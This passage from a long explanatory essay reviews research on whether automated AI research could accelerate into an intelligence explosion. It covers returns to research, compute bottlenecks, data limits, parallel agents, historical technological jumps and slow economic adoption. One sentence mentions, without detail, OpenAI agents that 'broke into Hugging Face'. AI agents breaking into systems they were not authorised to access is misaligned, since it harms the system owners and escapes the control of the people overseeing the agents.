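The cost of answering science questions is the most relevant measure for Tadepalli's model, because the cost of running a finished AI model determines how many automated researchers a company can afford. Tadepalli therefore gives it half the weight in the average. But the estimate is based on a small number of openly released models over about a year and a half, and its 90% range is 1.5-fold to 6.8-fold. The training figures cover roughly a decade but are less relevant to the size of an automated workforce.

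The lowest figure comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a 2025 paper by Hans Gundlach and colleagues. They retrained older kinds of model with and without particular innovations, and extrapolated the results to the largest training runs. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but found that most of it came from innovations that help far more in large training runs than in small ones, such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Without the gains that depended on scale, efficiency improved only about 2.6-fold over the same period.

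This matters because a software-driven intelligence explosion would have to happen without any growth in compute. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms help only up to a limit set by the size of the training run. At that limit, researchers could keep inventing better algorithms, but AI would get no more capable until the company had more chips.

Cunningham and colleagues point out that the history could also have a more hopeful explanation. Researchers may have found methods that suit large training runs because they expected runs to keep growing. If compute stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for methods that make better use of a fixed amount, as university laboratories already do.

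The implied *r* of 0.1 is therefore probably too pessimistic for a company that already has enormous computing power and has its AI researchers work on using it better. But an estimate that counts the whole historical gain is probably too optimistic, because some of that gain was possible only while compute was growing.

### Is progress sustaining itself already?

Cunningham and colleagues test the feedback as it works today, with people and AI doing research together. They measure AI's abilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. In their data, doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index.

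They set the returns to research at 1, because both efficiency and research inputs had been roughly tripling each year. Progress would then sustain itself if the extra 4.5 points roughly doubled research productivity, a gain of about 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet this condition if switching to the newer model had made its research 15% more productive.

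For comparison, they estimate that each point has added about 9% to productivity so far, well short of 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made programmers more productive. By spring 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated a fourfold gain, and the estimate spreads that gain evenly over the 16 points.

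Even 9% is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff very likely exaggerated their gain, and if the true gain was twofold, each point added only about 4%. Research output also depends on compute, not only on the staff's productivity.

But the average could hide a recent rise. If the first eight points made research 1.2 times as productive and the next eight supplied the rest of the fourfold gain, each of the later points would have added about 16%, just above the threshold. Nobody has measured the gain from each new model separately, but Cunningham and colleagues think it has been growing. They don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration soon.

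### Can these estimates all be right?

The claims that automated research would accelerate itself and that today's feedback is too weak are compatible, because they describe different stages of automation. At 9% per point, a doubling of efficiency now makes research about 1.5 times as productive, which is a little over half a doubling. Even if *r* were 1.4, as in Chan and colleagues' calculation, that increase would produce only about 0.8 of a further doubling of efficiency, and the effect would shrink with each round. If AI did all the research, a doubling of efficiency would double the workforce, and the same *r* would produce 1.4 further doublings.

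So the feedback could be too weak in 2026 but become strong enough as AI takes over the remaining work. If *r* is below 1, though, even full automation won't make progress accelerate itself.

The estimates agree partly because they share people and data. Davidson and Eth helped write Chan and colleagues' paper, which takes its values from Ho and Whitfill. Whitfill also worked with Cunningham and colleagues. Cunningham and colleagues and Tadepalli both use a 2024 study of how fast language-model training became more efficient. The several results close to 1 are therefore weaker evidence than they would be if separate teams had reached them with separate data.

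All of them also use the history of human research to predict how AI would perform. A July 2026 METR experiment, which Cunningham and colleagues describe, gives some reason to doubt this approach. AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train quickly. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. Money spent on people kept producing improvements for much longer. If automated researchers run out of good ideas this quickly, an *r* estimated from human research is too high for them. But the agents' results came from a single run on a single task, and newer models might get much further.

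Even if researchers measure an acceleration in AI progress, it might not last. Suppose training a model involves two equally expensive steps and AI learns to improve only one of them. Progress would speed up for a while, but even making that step free would only halve the total cost. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most with improvements that take few resources to check, such as making existing code run faster.

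### Why history says so little about r

Ideas travel between fields, so it is hard to say whose work produced a given improvement. Language models rely on "residual connections", a way of passing information through a model. Computer-vision researchers developed the technique, so a count of language papers leaves out their work. Counting OpenAI's staff also leaves out the academics whose work the company uses. Ho and Whitfill suspect that such omissions make their estimates of *r* too low. Academic research has probably grown more slowly than the companies, so including it would lower the measured growth in effort and raise *r*. Nobody knows by how much, because many academic papers have nothing to do with better language models.

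Economists have the same trouble with older technologies. Erdil and colleagues quote Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who wanted to include the falling price of light in a well-known study of research productivity. They left it out because the decline had depended on work as varied as electric generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs, and they couldn't work out which research to count.

The data are often too noisy to show that research effort matters at all. Erdil and colleagues suggest that any measure of effort should at least explain progress better than an equation in which effort has no effect, but they found that measures often fail this test. Since research obviously does contribute to progress, these failures show how little anyone can learn about the size of *r* from the data.

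Language models pose a further problem because staff, compute and efficiency all grew quickly over the same years. If larger training runs made some of the new methods possible, researchers may be crediting staff with gains that came from compute. Chan and colleagues say this would make existing estimates of *r* too high for a period in which compute stopped growing. They also note that most estimates ignore improvements made after the main training run, such as teaching a model to use tools, which biases *r* downward.

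Measures of efficiency are no better. Ho and Whitfill had only an average growth rate for language models, so they had to assume steady progress, even though the arrival of reasoning models may have sped it up. Tadepalli's figure for staff growth mostly covers the period since late 2022, while his preferred measure of efficiency covers April 2024 to November 2025. Because the periods differ, dividing one figure by the other could give a misleading answer even if both were accurate.

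### What would improve the estimates

AI companies already have much of the missing information. Cunningham and colleagues want them to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, how much compute they have used to train models since 2024, and how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems that do research. The division of spending is useful because a company that spends well will spend more on whatever adds most to its research, so we can estimate from its budget roughly how much it expects to gain from more staff or more compute. No public data exist on how much companies spend on running AI for their own research.

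Anthropic could also help by publishing all 378 task categories and their ratings, instead of only the totals. Outsiders could then measure directly how fast AI is taking over research, which Tadepalli had to infer from 15 long tasks.

Better records would not solve the problem that everything has grown at once, so Ho and Whitfill recommend experiments, such as giving researchers randomly chosen amounts of compute and seeing how many useful improvements they find. They also suggest testing whether methods that work in small training runs keep working in large ones, and how much of the apparent progress in algorithms comes from better data. The most informative tests might need a training run as large as those of the leading companies, which few others could afford.

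Cunningham and colleagues suggest cheaper versions. A company could vary the amount of AI labour a team gets instead of the number of people. It could also ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute or both, but programmers have a poor record of judging their own speed, so the answers may be unreliable. A company could test whether the 15% threshold has been crossed by giving a new model to randomly chosen teams while others keep the old one, then comparing how much research each group completes.

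## Could compute, data or slow experiments hold progress back?

Estimates of *r* indicate whether automated research would accelerate if it needed only researchers. But research also needs chips for experiments, data for training and time, and some tasks may still require people. A shortage of any of these could prevent an acceleration, slow it down, or end it after a brief period. Researchers have tried to measure the effect of scarce chips and have projected the supply of human-written text. The arguments about time and about tasks that require people rest mostly on theory and a few small experiments.

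### Many researchers, few chips

A laboratory with ten researchers and enough chips for ten experiments a week could hire 990 more researchers without buying more chips. If researchers learn only by running experiments, the laboratory would learn about as much as before. Labour and compute would then be complements, meaning that more of one is little use without more of the other. But the new researchers might choose better experiments, design smaller ones that answer the same questions, or catch mistakes before a run starts. To the extent that they can, labour substitutes for compute.

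Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). Inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1, and at 0 neither can replace the other at all. The usual formula is:

research effort = [γ · K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) · L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

*K* is the compute available for experiments, *L* is the number of researchers, and γ (gamma) is the weight on compute. The table shows how much research effort would grow if the number of researchers rose while compute stayed the same, assuming the two have equal weight.

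| σ | With 100 times as many researchers | With 1 million times as many |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no change | no change |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0.89 | 7 times | 75 times |
| 1 | 10 times | 1,000 times |
| 2.58 | 35 times | 320,000 times |

If σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling, however many AI researchers a company runs. The ceiling is twice the starting level when σ is 0.5 and roughly 300 times when σ is 0.89. A low ceiling would prevent an explosion, but a high one would stop it only after enormous gains. If σ is above 1, progress still accelerates when *r* exceeds 1. If σ is exactly 1, *r* has to exceed 1/(1−γ), where γ is the weight of compute. If that weight is two-thirds, *r* has to exceed 3, which is higher than any of the central estimates.

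Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their 27 observations each cover one company in one year. Over this period, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. A company that can easily replace researchers with compute should respond by using far more compute per researcher, while a company that can't should keep the ratio about the same.

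The companies used far more compute per researcher, and the simplest version of the calculation gives a σ of 2.58. If σ is that high, compute would not be a major obstacle to an intelligence explosion.

The second version measures compute by the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest model. Each arithmetic operation became cheaper, but the largest models grew so quickly that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages. Companies spent a growing share of their money on compute even as this price rose, which suggests that they couldn't replace it with more researchers. This version estimates σ at −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, a million extra researchers would achieve nothing without more chips.

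Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis with different years, with DeepMind alone and with other price measures, and the two versions still gave conflicting results. They describe the first version as consistently showing substitutes, but in one check a different way of calculating compute prices lowered its σ to 0.89, too close to 1 to tell whether the true value is above or below it.

### Do experiments have to grow with the models?

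The two versions differ on whether useful experiments must get bigger as the largest models do. Some must, since a company that tested the transformer only in small training runs, where it helps much less, might have passed it over. But researchers already predict the performance of large models from much smaller ones, and Chan and colleagues think more research could improve those predictions.

A one-time improvement in using small experiments to predict how large models behave wouldn't be enough. If experiments a thousandth of the size of the largest model became reliable, a company could run a thousand times as many, but that number would stay fixed while the AI workforce kept growing. According to Whitfill and Wu, more efficient algorithms don't help either, because they reduce the compute needed for experiments and for the largest training runs by the same proportion. To escape this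 limit for good, AI researchers would have to keep learning more from each unit of compute, or find improvements that need no experiments.

Companies spend heavily on experiments. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and that only about 10% of it paid for the final training runs of the models it released. The other 90% went on experiments and related work, such as basic research and generating synthetic data. Cunningham and colleagues report similar proportions for Chinese companies.

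That is hard to reconcile with the data behind the estimates of σ. No company publishes its research compute for each year, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of training compute, the ratio that the news site The Information reported for OpenAI in 2024. The two sources may divide research from training differently, but using the wrong ratio wouldn't affect the estimates if the true ratio had stayed constant. If companies have been devoting a growing share of their chips to experiments, however, both estimates could be wrong. The second is especially fragile because the one-third assumption implies that every company could run the same number of frontier-sized experiments every year, so the data can't show what happens when that number changes.

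A σ of zero is also hard to reconcile with METR's tentative finding that AI accounted for most of the recent doubling in Anthropic's pace of progress. If σ were zero, more labour alone should have achieved nothing, although Anthropic was also adding chips. OpenAI's behaviour also suggests that σ is above zero. Cunningham and colleagues quote its July 2026 statement that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. OpenAI evidently thinks some chips are more useful for running AI workers than for running another experiment, but it hasn't said how large the share now is.

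Even forecasters who expect a fast takeoff assume that experiments will need more chips than the AI researchers will. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that the leading company will use 35% of its compute for experiments and 5–10% to run its AI researchers.

Compute could prevent a software-driven explosion, but nobody yet knows whether it would. The historical data are a poor guide to a laboratory with a million times as many researchers per chip, because no company has come close to that ratio.

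### Running out of human text

Language models learned most of what they know from text people put on the internet. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that the supply of such text is growing too slowly to sustain even the current rate of progress beyond 2028. Companies also pay experts to demonstrate difficult tasks, but people may struggle to produce useful demonstrations for an AI that is already better than they are.

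The best reply to the concern about data is that models no longer depend only on human examples. In mathematics, programming and much of AI research, they can learn from their own attempts, because a computer can check which ones worked.

It is less clear how much past progress came from better data. Cunningham and colleagues cite the researcher Beren Millidge, who argues that "most algorithmic progress is data progress", but also a 2024 study that found that most new methods let models learn more from the same data. If Millidge is right, some of the gains can't be repeated. Filtering bad text out of a training set, for example, seems to be a one-time improvement. But companies can keep building new exercises for models to practise on, and AI may learn to build them itself.

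A shortage of data would probably do more to confine an acceleration to certain areas than to prevent it. Cunningham and colleagues separate the abilities that help AI improve algorithms from those that matter to the rest of the economy. A feedback loop in AI research needs only the first kind. AI could therefore keep getting better at writing and optimising software while improving slowly at medicine or management, where mistakes take months to show up and results are hard to score. Forethought likewise expects fields such as mathematics and computer science to speed up far more than drug development or particle physics.

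If AI progress sped up only in software and mathematics, that would be remarkable, but it wouldn't be a takeoff in the sense of AI far surpassing people at most intellectual work. It might become one if AI researchers found a way for models to learn from far fewer examples, since that would help in every field where data is scarce.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) raises a more basic worry that AI trained mainly on the products of human thought may be unable to get beyond human concepts, which it calls the "abstraction barrier". The AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture is evidence against a strict version of this, because it contains a new construction. But a computer could check that proof, so it is little evidence about whether AI can form new concepts in fields where results can't be checked that way.

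### Waiting for results

The longest training runs take three months or more. A company that needed a full run for each new generation, and did the runs one after another, could produce at most four generations a year. Ord showed that a fixed delay rules out infinite progress by a finite date, but four large improvements in a year could still produce a fast takeoff.

Companies could also shorten the delay. If training became ten times as efficient, a three-month run would take about nine days. But the resulting model would be no more capable than before, so a company has to split each efficiency gain between training faster and training a better model. Companies can also keep improving a model after its main training run, as they already do. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either method can go, and that there is no direct evidence on how much slow processes would hold research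 back.

*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) gives a small example of limited compute and slow experiments delaying research. An AI agent spent several weeks looking for better model designs, and for about 90% of that time it was waiting in a computing queue or waiting for a model to train. Infinitely fast thinking would have saved at most about a tenth of the time. But the researchers had told the agent to run one job at a time. With more chips and different instructions, it could have run many at once.

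The Jones equation has no limit on how far research can be split up in this way. Even if λ is only 0.6, which allows for a lot of duplicated effort, a million times as many researchers would make progress about 4,000 times as fast and do a year's research in a little over two hours.

Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, finds this implausible in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). Trammell imagines a factory where robots build robots. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in the next ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test each improvement before starting on the next. Better tools, such as an accurate simulation of the production line, could help by letting them test many changes at once.

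Trammell calls such tools "parallelisation technology" and argues that research effort is limited by whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the tools for using them all at once. If the tools improve at least as fast as the AI workforce grows, the standard models are right. If they improve more slowly, but still faster than technology in general, an explosion still happens, but later. If they improve only fast enough to support exponential growth, automation speeds up progress but doesn't make it accelerate indefinitely.

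AIs doing research should be easier to coordinate than human researchers. New copies can start work knowing everything the others know, and they can share code and results without years of training. Trammell expects a large jump in how many researchers can usefully work together when AI takes over research, and thinks automation will probably still produce a technological explosion. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

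Researchers have hardly begun to measure this. In *ResearchGym* (2026), agents that could run several experiments in parallel did no better than agents that ran them in sequence, and sometimes did worse, because they spent their time fixing coordination failures. In *AIRA_2* (2026), adding parallel workers kept improving the results when new attempts built on the best earlier ones, but workers that didn't share results soon did no better than a single processor. Both papers tested agents from early 2026 on small problems. By the summer, the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had coordinated on a much larger scale.

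Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of agents the same problem and the same amount of time, to see when extra agents stop helping. The argument that parallel work has a limit is good, but nobody can put a number on that limit until someone runs this test at scale. *From AGI to ASI*, on the other hand, calls it a strong assumption that millions of artificial researchers would have a negligible effect. Both points can be true, since a million artificial researchers might do only the work of ten thousand, which would still be more than the research staff of any AI company.

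*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) argues that if 90% of scientific work is routine and 10% is a chain of insights, each depending on the last, then AI can make science at most about ten times as fast. The arithmetic is correct, but the 10% is an assumption. And although the insights must come in order, an AI that thinks faster than a person could still have each one sooner.

### Tasks that AI can't do

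The same arithmetic applies to any task that AI can't take over. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a group of economists who emphasise such "weak links", including Charles Jones, whose equation underlies most models of an intelligence explosion. In Benjamin Jones's *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), AI's effect on a field depends on the share of tasks AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are.

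Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, reply that the weak links may change over time. If AI halves the share of work left to people every four months, the greatest possible speed-up doubles every four months, from 10 times to 20 and then 40. Progress keeps accelerating even though there is always a bottleneck. They show that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth as long as automation advances fast enough. Tadepalli's condition on capability is similar.

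This result shows only what is possible. Nobody has good data on which research tasks will be hardest to automate, and the share of tasks left to automate may shrink quickly at first and then stop shrinking. AI could also run out of improvements to make in the tasks it is good at. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of low-level code that already reaches half of a chip's theoretical maximum performance. No AI could make that code more than twice as fast on that chip, so progress there would stop after a spurt.

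Davidson and colleagues also consider feedback loops beyond software. In their model, progress in one field makes research in others more productive, so better AI helps design better chips, which run more AI. Better AI also raises economic output, and some of the extra money pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

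The other feedback loops might therefore make up for a weak software loop. If each doubling of algorithmic efficiency led, through better research alone, to only 0.8 of a further doubling, progress would fade. But if the revenue from better AI also bought enough chips and data to add another 0.3, the total would be 1.1 and progress would accelerate. A compute shortage might then prevent a software-driven explosion but only delay a broader one, depending on how quickly companies could get more chips and power. For now, the revenue loop depends largely on investors' expectations, because investors fund more of AI companies' spending than customers do.

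In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues found that automating all software research and 5% of research in other fields led to infinite growth within six years. The infinite growth shouldn't be taken literally, but six years is extremely fast by the standards of economic history. It is also much slower than a takeoff lasting months, although AI could pass the level of superintelligence well before the six years are up.

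The broader loops look more reliable but take longer. In an essay that Davidson co-wrote, Forethought gave about a 50% chance that the software loop could sustain an acceleration by itself, 65% for better chip designs and 80% for producing more chips. These are judgements supported only by qualitative arguments. Producing more chips is the loop most likely to keep going, but it is the least able to produce a fast takeoff because new chips take years to arrive.

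## Do earlier technologies show sudden jumps or slow adoption?

The arguments about feedback and bottlenecks mostly concern AI research. We can also look at how often other technologies have improved suddenly, and how long people then took to use them.

### Jumps measured in years

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, extended until 2020) measures a jump by how many years ahead of the earlier trend it came. Suppose a technology had been improving by two units a year and stood at 600 units five years ago. An invention that takes it to 800 delivers 100 years of progress in five, a jump of 95 years. The researchers recorded jumps of more than ten years and classed those of 100 years or more as large. They called a jump robust if it lay clearly outside any plausible continuation of the earlier trend.

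*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) examines 38 trends, including ship size, bridge spans and the speed of crossing the Atlantic. Twelve of them, or 32%, had at least one large and robust jump. All of these jumps came from ten events, including the building of an Egyptian pyramid, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic and the first nuclear weapons.

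Over about a thousand years, explosives had improved from roughly half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to roughly twice. The nuclear bombs of 1945 were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT by the same measure. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* equates the jump to about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate, and attributes its size to the gap between the energy in atomic nuclei and the energy in chemical bonds. AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?* points out that nobody could have built a nuclear bomb only slightly better than TNT, so the first one was bound to be a large jump whenever it came.

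The cost of explosive power may not have dropped suddenly, though. An early atomic bomb cost about $17,000 per ton of TNT equivalent in 2014 dollars, excluding development, while TNT itself cost about $10,000 a ton. The comparison is rough because the TNT figure leaves out the other parts of a conventional bomb.

Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, explains that the usual analogy between AI and the bomb refers to a nuclear pile, which goes from almost inert to extremely reactive as someone adds a little more fuel. The pile stands for AI self-improvement passing a threshold, and the bomb's 7,000-year jump in explosive power is not evidence that this will happen.

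The Atlantic flight of 1919 is probably a better guide to how AI could jump. Aircraft had been getting faster for years, but none could fly far enough to compete with ocean liners. When their range reached the width of the ocean, the record speed for a crossing roughly quadrupled. Christiano argues that someone always builds a slightly worse version first. That was true of aircraft, but the slightly worse version was useless for crossing the Atlantic. An AI that can do nine-tenths of a job might be similarly useless. But anyone who had followed both the speed and range of aircraft could have predicted the jump.

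### What the base rate can tell us about AI

The 32% figure is too high for technology in general because the researchers searched for jumps. AI Impacts (2019) says it started from around ninety suggestions of technologies that might have jumped, many of them answers to questions on Facebook and Quora. A separate count, *A prior for technological discontinuities*, found big jumps in 12 of 50 technologies. It assumes that a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which would reduce the share to 8%.

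Jumps were also more common in features of products, such as the size of a ship, which averaged 4.6 jumps each, than in all other measures, which averaged 0.7. The general usefulness of AI is closer to those other measures. Neither of the two AI trends in the study, in chess and image recognition, had a jump of ten years' progress or more.

But the study's definition of a jump makes it a poor test of fast takeoff. Aschenbrenner predicted a decade of algorithmic progress in one year, which AI Impacts' method would count as a jump of only nine years, too small to record. A 100-year jump would be absurdly large in AI, because it would take more than 130 doublings of algorithmic efficiency if efficiency doubles every nine months. The rarity of large jumps is a reason to doubt that superintelligence will appear with no useful predecessor, but it has little bearing on whether steady progress could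 become ten times as fast.

Sharp changes of pace are a closer parallel, and they were fairly common, occurring in 15 of the 38 trends. The record temperature for superconductors (materials that carry electricity without resistance) rose by 0.4 degrees a year before a discovery in 1987 and by 5.7 degrees a year after it. The annual gain in record airspeed went from 16 miles per hour to 129. In 14 of the 15 trends, a change of pace coincided with a jump, though Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking.

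Those technologies moved to a faster pace but did not keep accelerating indefinitely. The size of the Royal Navy's largest warships, by contrast, followed a curve that, if extended, would have reached infinity in the late 1860s. About a decade before that date, the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel built the *Great Eastern*, a passenger ship about five times as heavy as any before it. It lost money for years, its holds never filled, and no American dry dock could take it for repairs. By many measures, nobody built a larger ship for forty years.

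### More researchers and harder ideas

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, found that steady progress takes more and more researchers. Doubling the density of computer chips on the usual schedule now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They found similar declines in research productivity in every industry, product and group of firms they examined.

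The chip figures lend some support to the idea of an intelligence explosion, although they are often cited against it. Chip density doubled every two years, or about 20 times in four decades, while the number of researchers grew 18-fold, which is a little over four doublings. Each doubling of research effort therefore went with nearly five doublings of density, an *r* of almost 5. Ideas got harder to find, but progress would still have accelerated if every doubling of density had also doubled the number of researchers. Bloom and colleagues' estimates for the American economy as a whole are far less favourable, and imply an *r* of about a third.

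Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, studied a period in which better technology did produce more researchers. His model assumes that everyone has the same chance of inventing something and that everyone can use an invention once it exists. Better technology feeds more people, who then make more inventions, so population should grow faster as it gets larger.

For most of history, the world's population grew faster as it got larger. It grew about 0.03% a year in 5000 BC, when there were some five million people, 0.3% in 1700, with 610 million, and 2% in 1960, with three billion. The ancient figures are partly guesswork, and the relationship is only loosely proportional, since population rose about 120-fold between 5000 BC and 1700 while its growth rate rose only tenfold. Kremer also compared societies that had no contact with one another for thousands of years. Those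 that started with more people had faster growth in technology and population.

Both findings can be true. Kremer shows that growth would have accelerated even if each invention had added only a fixed amount to technology, so that each doubling took twice as many inventions as the one before. Population grew enough in response to better technology to make up for the extra inventions needed. In a simple version of the model where land accounts for a third of output, doubling technology supports eight times as many people.

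Population growth has slowed since the 1960s. One explanation, which Kremer includes in a later version of the model, is that people have fewer children once they become rich, so extra output no longer produces extra inventors. AI labour could restore the connection, because a company with more money can buy more chips and run more AI researchers. Better software alone does so only partly, since doubling the efficiency of AI gives a company twice as many researchers on the same chips, not eight times as many. The comparison is loose because economic technology and algorithmic efficiency have different units, but Kremer's history seems to support the slower loop through revenue and chip production better than it supports an explosion in software alone.

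In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad disputes the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. The claim assumes very fast growth for a long time, which Thorstad considers extraordinary and in need of correspondingly strong evidence. Research usually gets harder, one slow step can hold up all the others, and computers eventually reach physical limits. He thinks earlier defenders of the idea, including Nick Bostrom, gave too little reason to expect AI to escape these problems.

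Thorstad also argues that intelligence may grow much more slowly than the resources put into it. Computing power has grown exponentially for decades, while performance at tasks such as chess has risen in roughly a straight line.

This last argument depends heavily on the scale. A chess player rated 400 points above an opponent is expected to score about ten times as many game points. If a program gains 400 rating points a decade, its rating rises in a straight line, but each version should outscore the one from ten years earlier by about ten to one. Intelligence has no natural unit, so we can't say whether that progress is slow.

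Thorstad is right about the burden of proof, especially as most estimates of *r* are too close to 1 to settle the question. His conclusion is strongest against forecasts of growth through many orders of magnitude. A forecast that AI research will run ten times as fast for a year or two requires much less growth, and diminishing returns might not slow research until after that period.

### The electric factory

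Even an AI takeoff in a laboratory might change little outside it for years. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for this in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI's transformative effects to be "slow (on the timescale of decades)", as quoted in Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*.

Their main example is the electrification of factories. Working electric motors existed by the 1880s, but factories didn't become much more productive until the 1920s. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that drove all the machines through shafts and belts. At first, owners replaced the engine with a big electric motor and changed nothing else, which gained them little. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and could arrange the machines in the order of the work. To do that, they had to redesign their buildings and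 reorganise their workers.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish inventing a method from making useful products, and both from diffusion, in which people start using the products and then adapt to them. In a conversation published by O'Reilly, Narayanan calls adaptation the slowest step, because whole industries and sometimes laws have to change. He doesn't expect recursive self-improvement to be an exception.

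Narayanan also thinks slow adoption will hold back improvements in AI itself. In slides published by the World Bank, he argues that AI has learned what it can from the internet and must now learn by doing, as self-driving cars did over decades. If so, developers would need people to use AI in hospitals and offices before it could get good at the work done there.

But factory electrification is a weak guide to AI research. AI companies make the technology they are adopting, face few outside rules that would slow them down, and can quickly change how they work, as the rising share of Anthropic's code that Claude writes shows. Slow adoption elsewhere would not prevent a feedback loop that needs only a few companies to adopt AI.

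The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* bases its reply on that loop. It predicts that AI will begin improving itself within two to ten years and become so capable that any estimate based on what AI can't do today will no longer hold. It also disputes that advanced AI would spread slowly. Unlike an electric motor, an AI that could do the work of managers and engineers could presumably help plan the new factory. But building it would still require permission and money.

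oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, makes a more modest objection. AI's effects may well arrive gradually at first, but it doesn't follow that AI will go on behaving like earlier technologies. That is correct as logic, though it gives no reason to expect a break at any particular time. The same essay argues that some of Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions about the limits of AI, in forecasting and persuasion, are already failing.

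In a September 2025 guide to their views, published in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that it is hard to find a middle ground between their essay and *AI 2027*.

### Good at AI research, less good at everything else

A possible middle position is that AI takes off in some kinds of work and not in others. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish a "narrow" ability to improve algorithms, which is all the feedback loop requires, from a "broad" ability to do economically valuable work in general.

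In their model, narrow ability accelerates if the total feedback strength is above 1. For broad ability to accelerate too, better algorithms must keep improving it at roughly the same rate. Suppose the feedback strength is 1.2, but each 1% gain in efficiency makes broad ability 0.3% less responsive to further gains. Subtracting 0.3 from 1.2 leaves 0.9, which is below 1, so AI research would speed up while AI's progress at other work slowed down. A shortage of data outside software could cause this slowdown.

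Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely than a broad one in the near term. It could still become broad if, for example, a system built to score well on benchmarks discovered a way for AI to keep learning while in use.

Rules and permissions can also slow change outside the laboratory, even in digital work. Luuk simulated a superintelligent agent that made discoveries 8.6 times as fast as an ordinary one when tests were quick. When a tenth of the possible discoveries required slow authorisation, its advantage fell to 2.8 times. Luuk assumed the length of the delay, but the reason for the result is general. An agent that causes almost no delay itself spends most of its time waiting for other people.

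A narrow takeoff could still matter a great deal to governments. Hacking is digital, its results are easy to check, and attackers don't wait for authorisation, so a state could face a serious change in its security well before AI had a visible effect on its economic statistics.

### Adoption, productivity and revenue in 2026

So far, evidence from the wider economy fits the normal-technology view. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives by Ivan Yotzov and colleagues. Nine in ten reported that AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. In *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent...* (November 2026), the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that output per hour had grown by 2.1% in a year, at the low end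 of the range of growth over the past two years.

People have started using AI quickly, but using it is different from reorganising work around it. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* reports 1.2 billion weekly users. Narayanan's slides cite earlier American figures showing that about 40% of adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. That was enough to raise labour productivity by between 0.125 and 0.875 percentage points. Radiologists have long been a standard example of a profession under threat, but their employment and wages were still rising when the journalist Derek Thompson reviewed the debate in May 2026.

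Official statistics probably miss part of the benefit of AI. Cunningham and colleagues cite experiments by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who asked people how much they would have to be paid to give up AI chatbots. The answers implied a value to users well above what the companies earn. But people can find a free chatbot useful even if AI is still far from automating the economy.

Revenue growth is the best evidence against slow adoption. Cunningham and colleagues report that AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year, with Anthropic a notable outlier. Few industries have ever grown that fast, and revenue is better evidence of usefulness than benchmark scores because customers usually pay for products they find useful. Growth has been uneven, though. OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from about $20 billion at the end of 2025 to about $50 billion in November 2026, but barely changed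 in the last two months of that period, according to *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating...* (Fortune, December 2026). $50 billion is only about 0.2% of American output.

These numbers are consistent with a fast takeoff, because *AI 2027* also predicts that AI research will speed up before most of the economy changes. They are better evidence against the idea that AI that excels at software will soon do everything else too. METR estimated that Anthropic's pace of progress had doubled, but national productivity figures show no comparable change. The executives' answers cover three years in which most of the available AI was much weaker than today's, so a similar survey in 2027 would be a fairer test.

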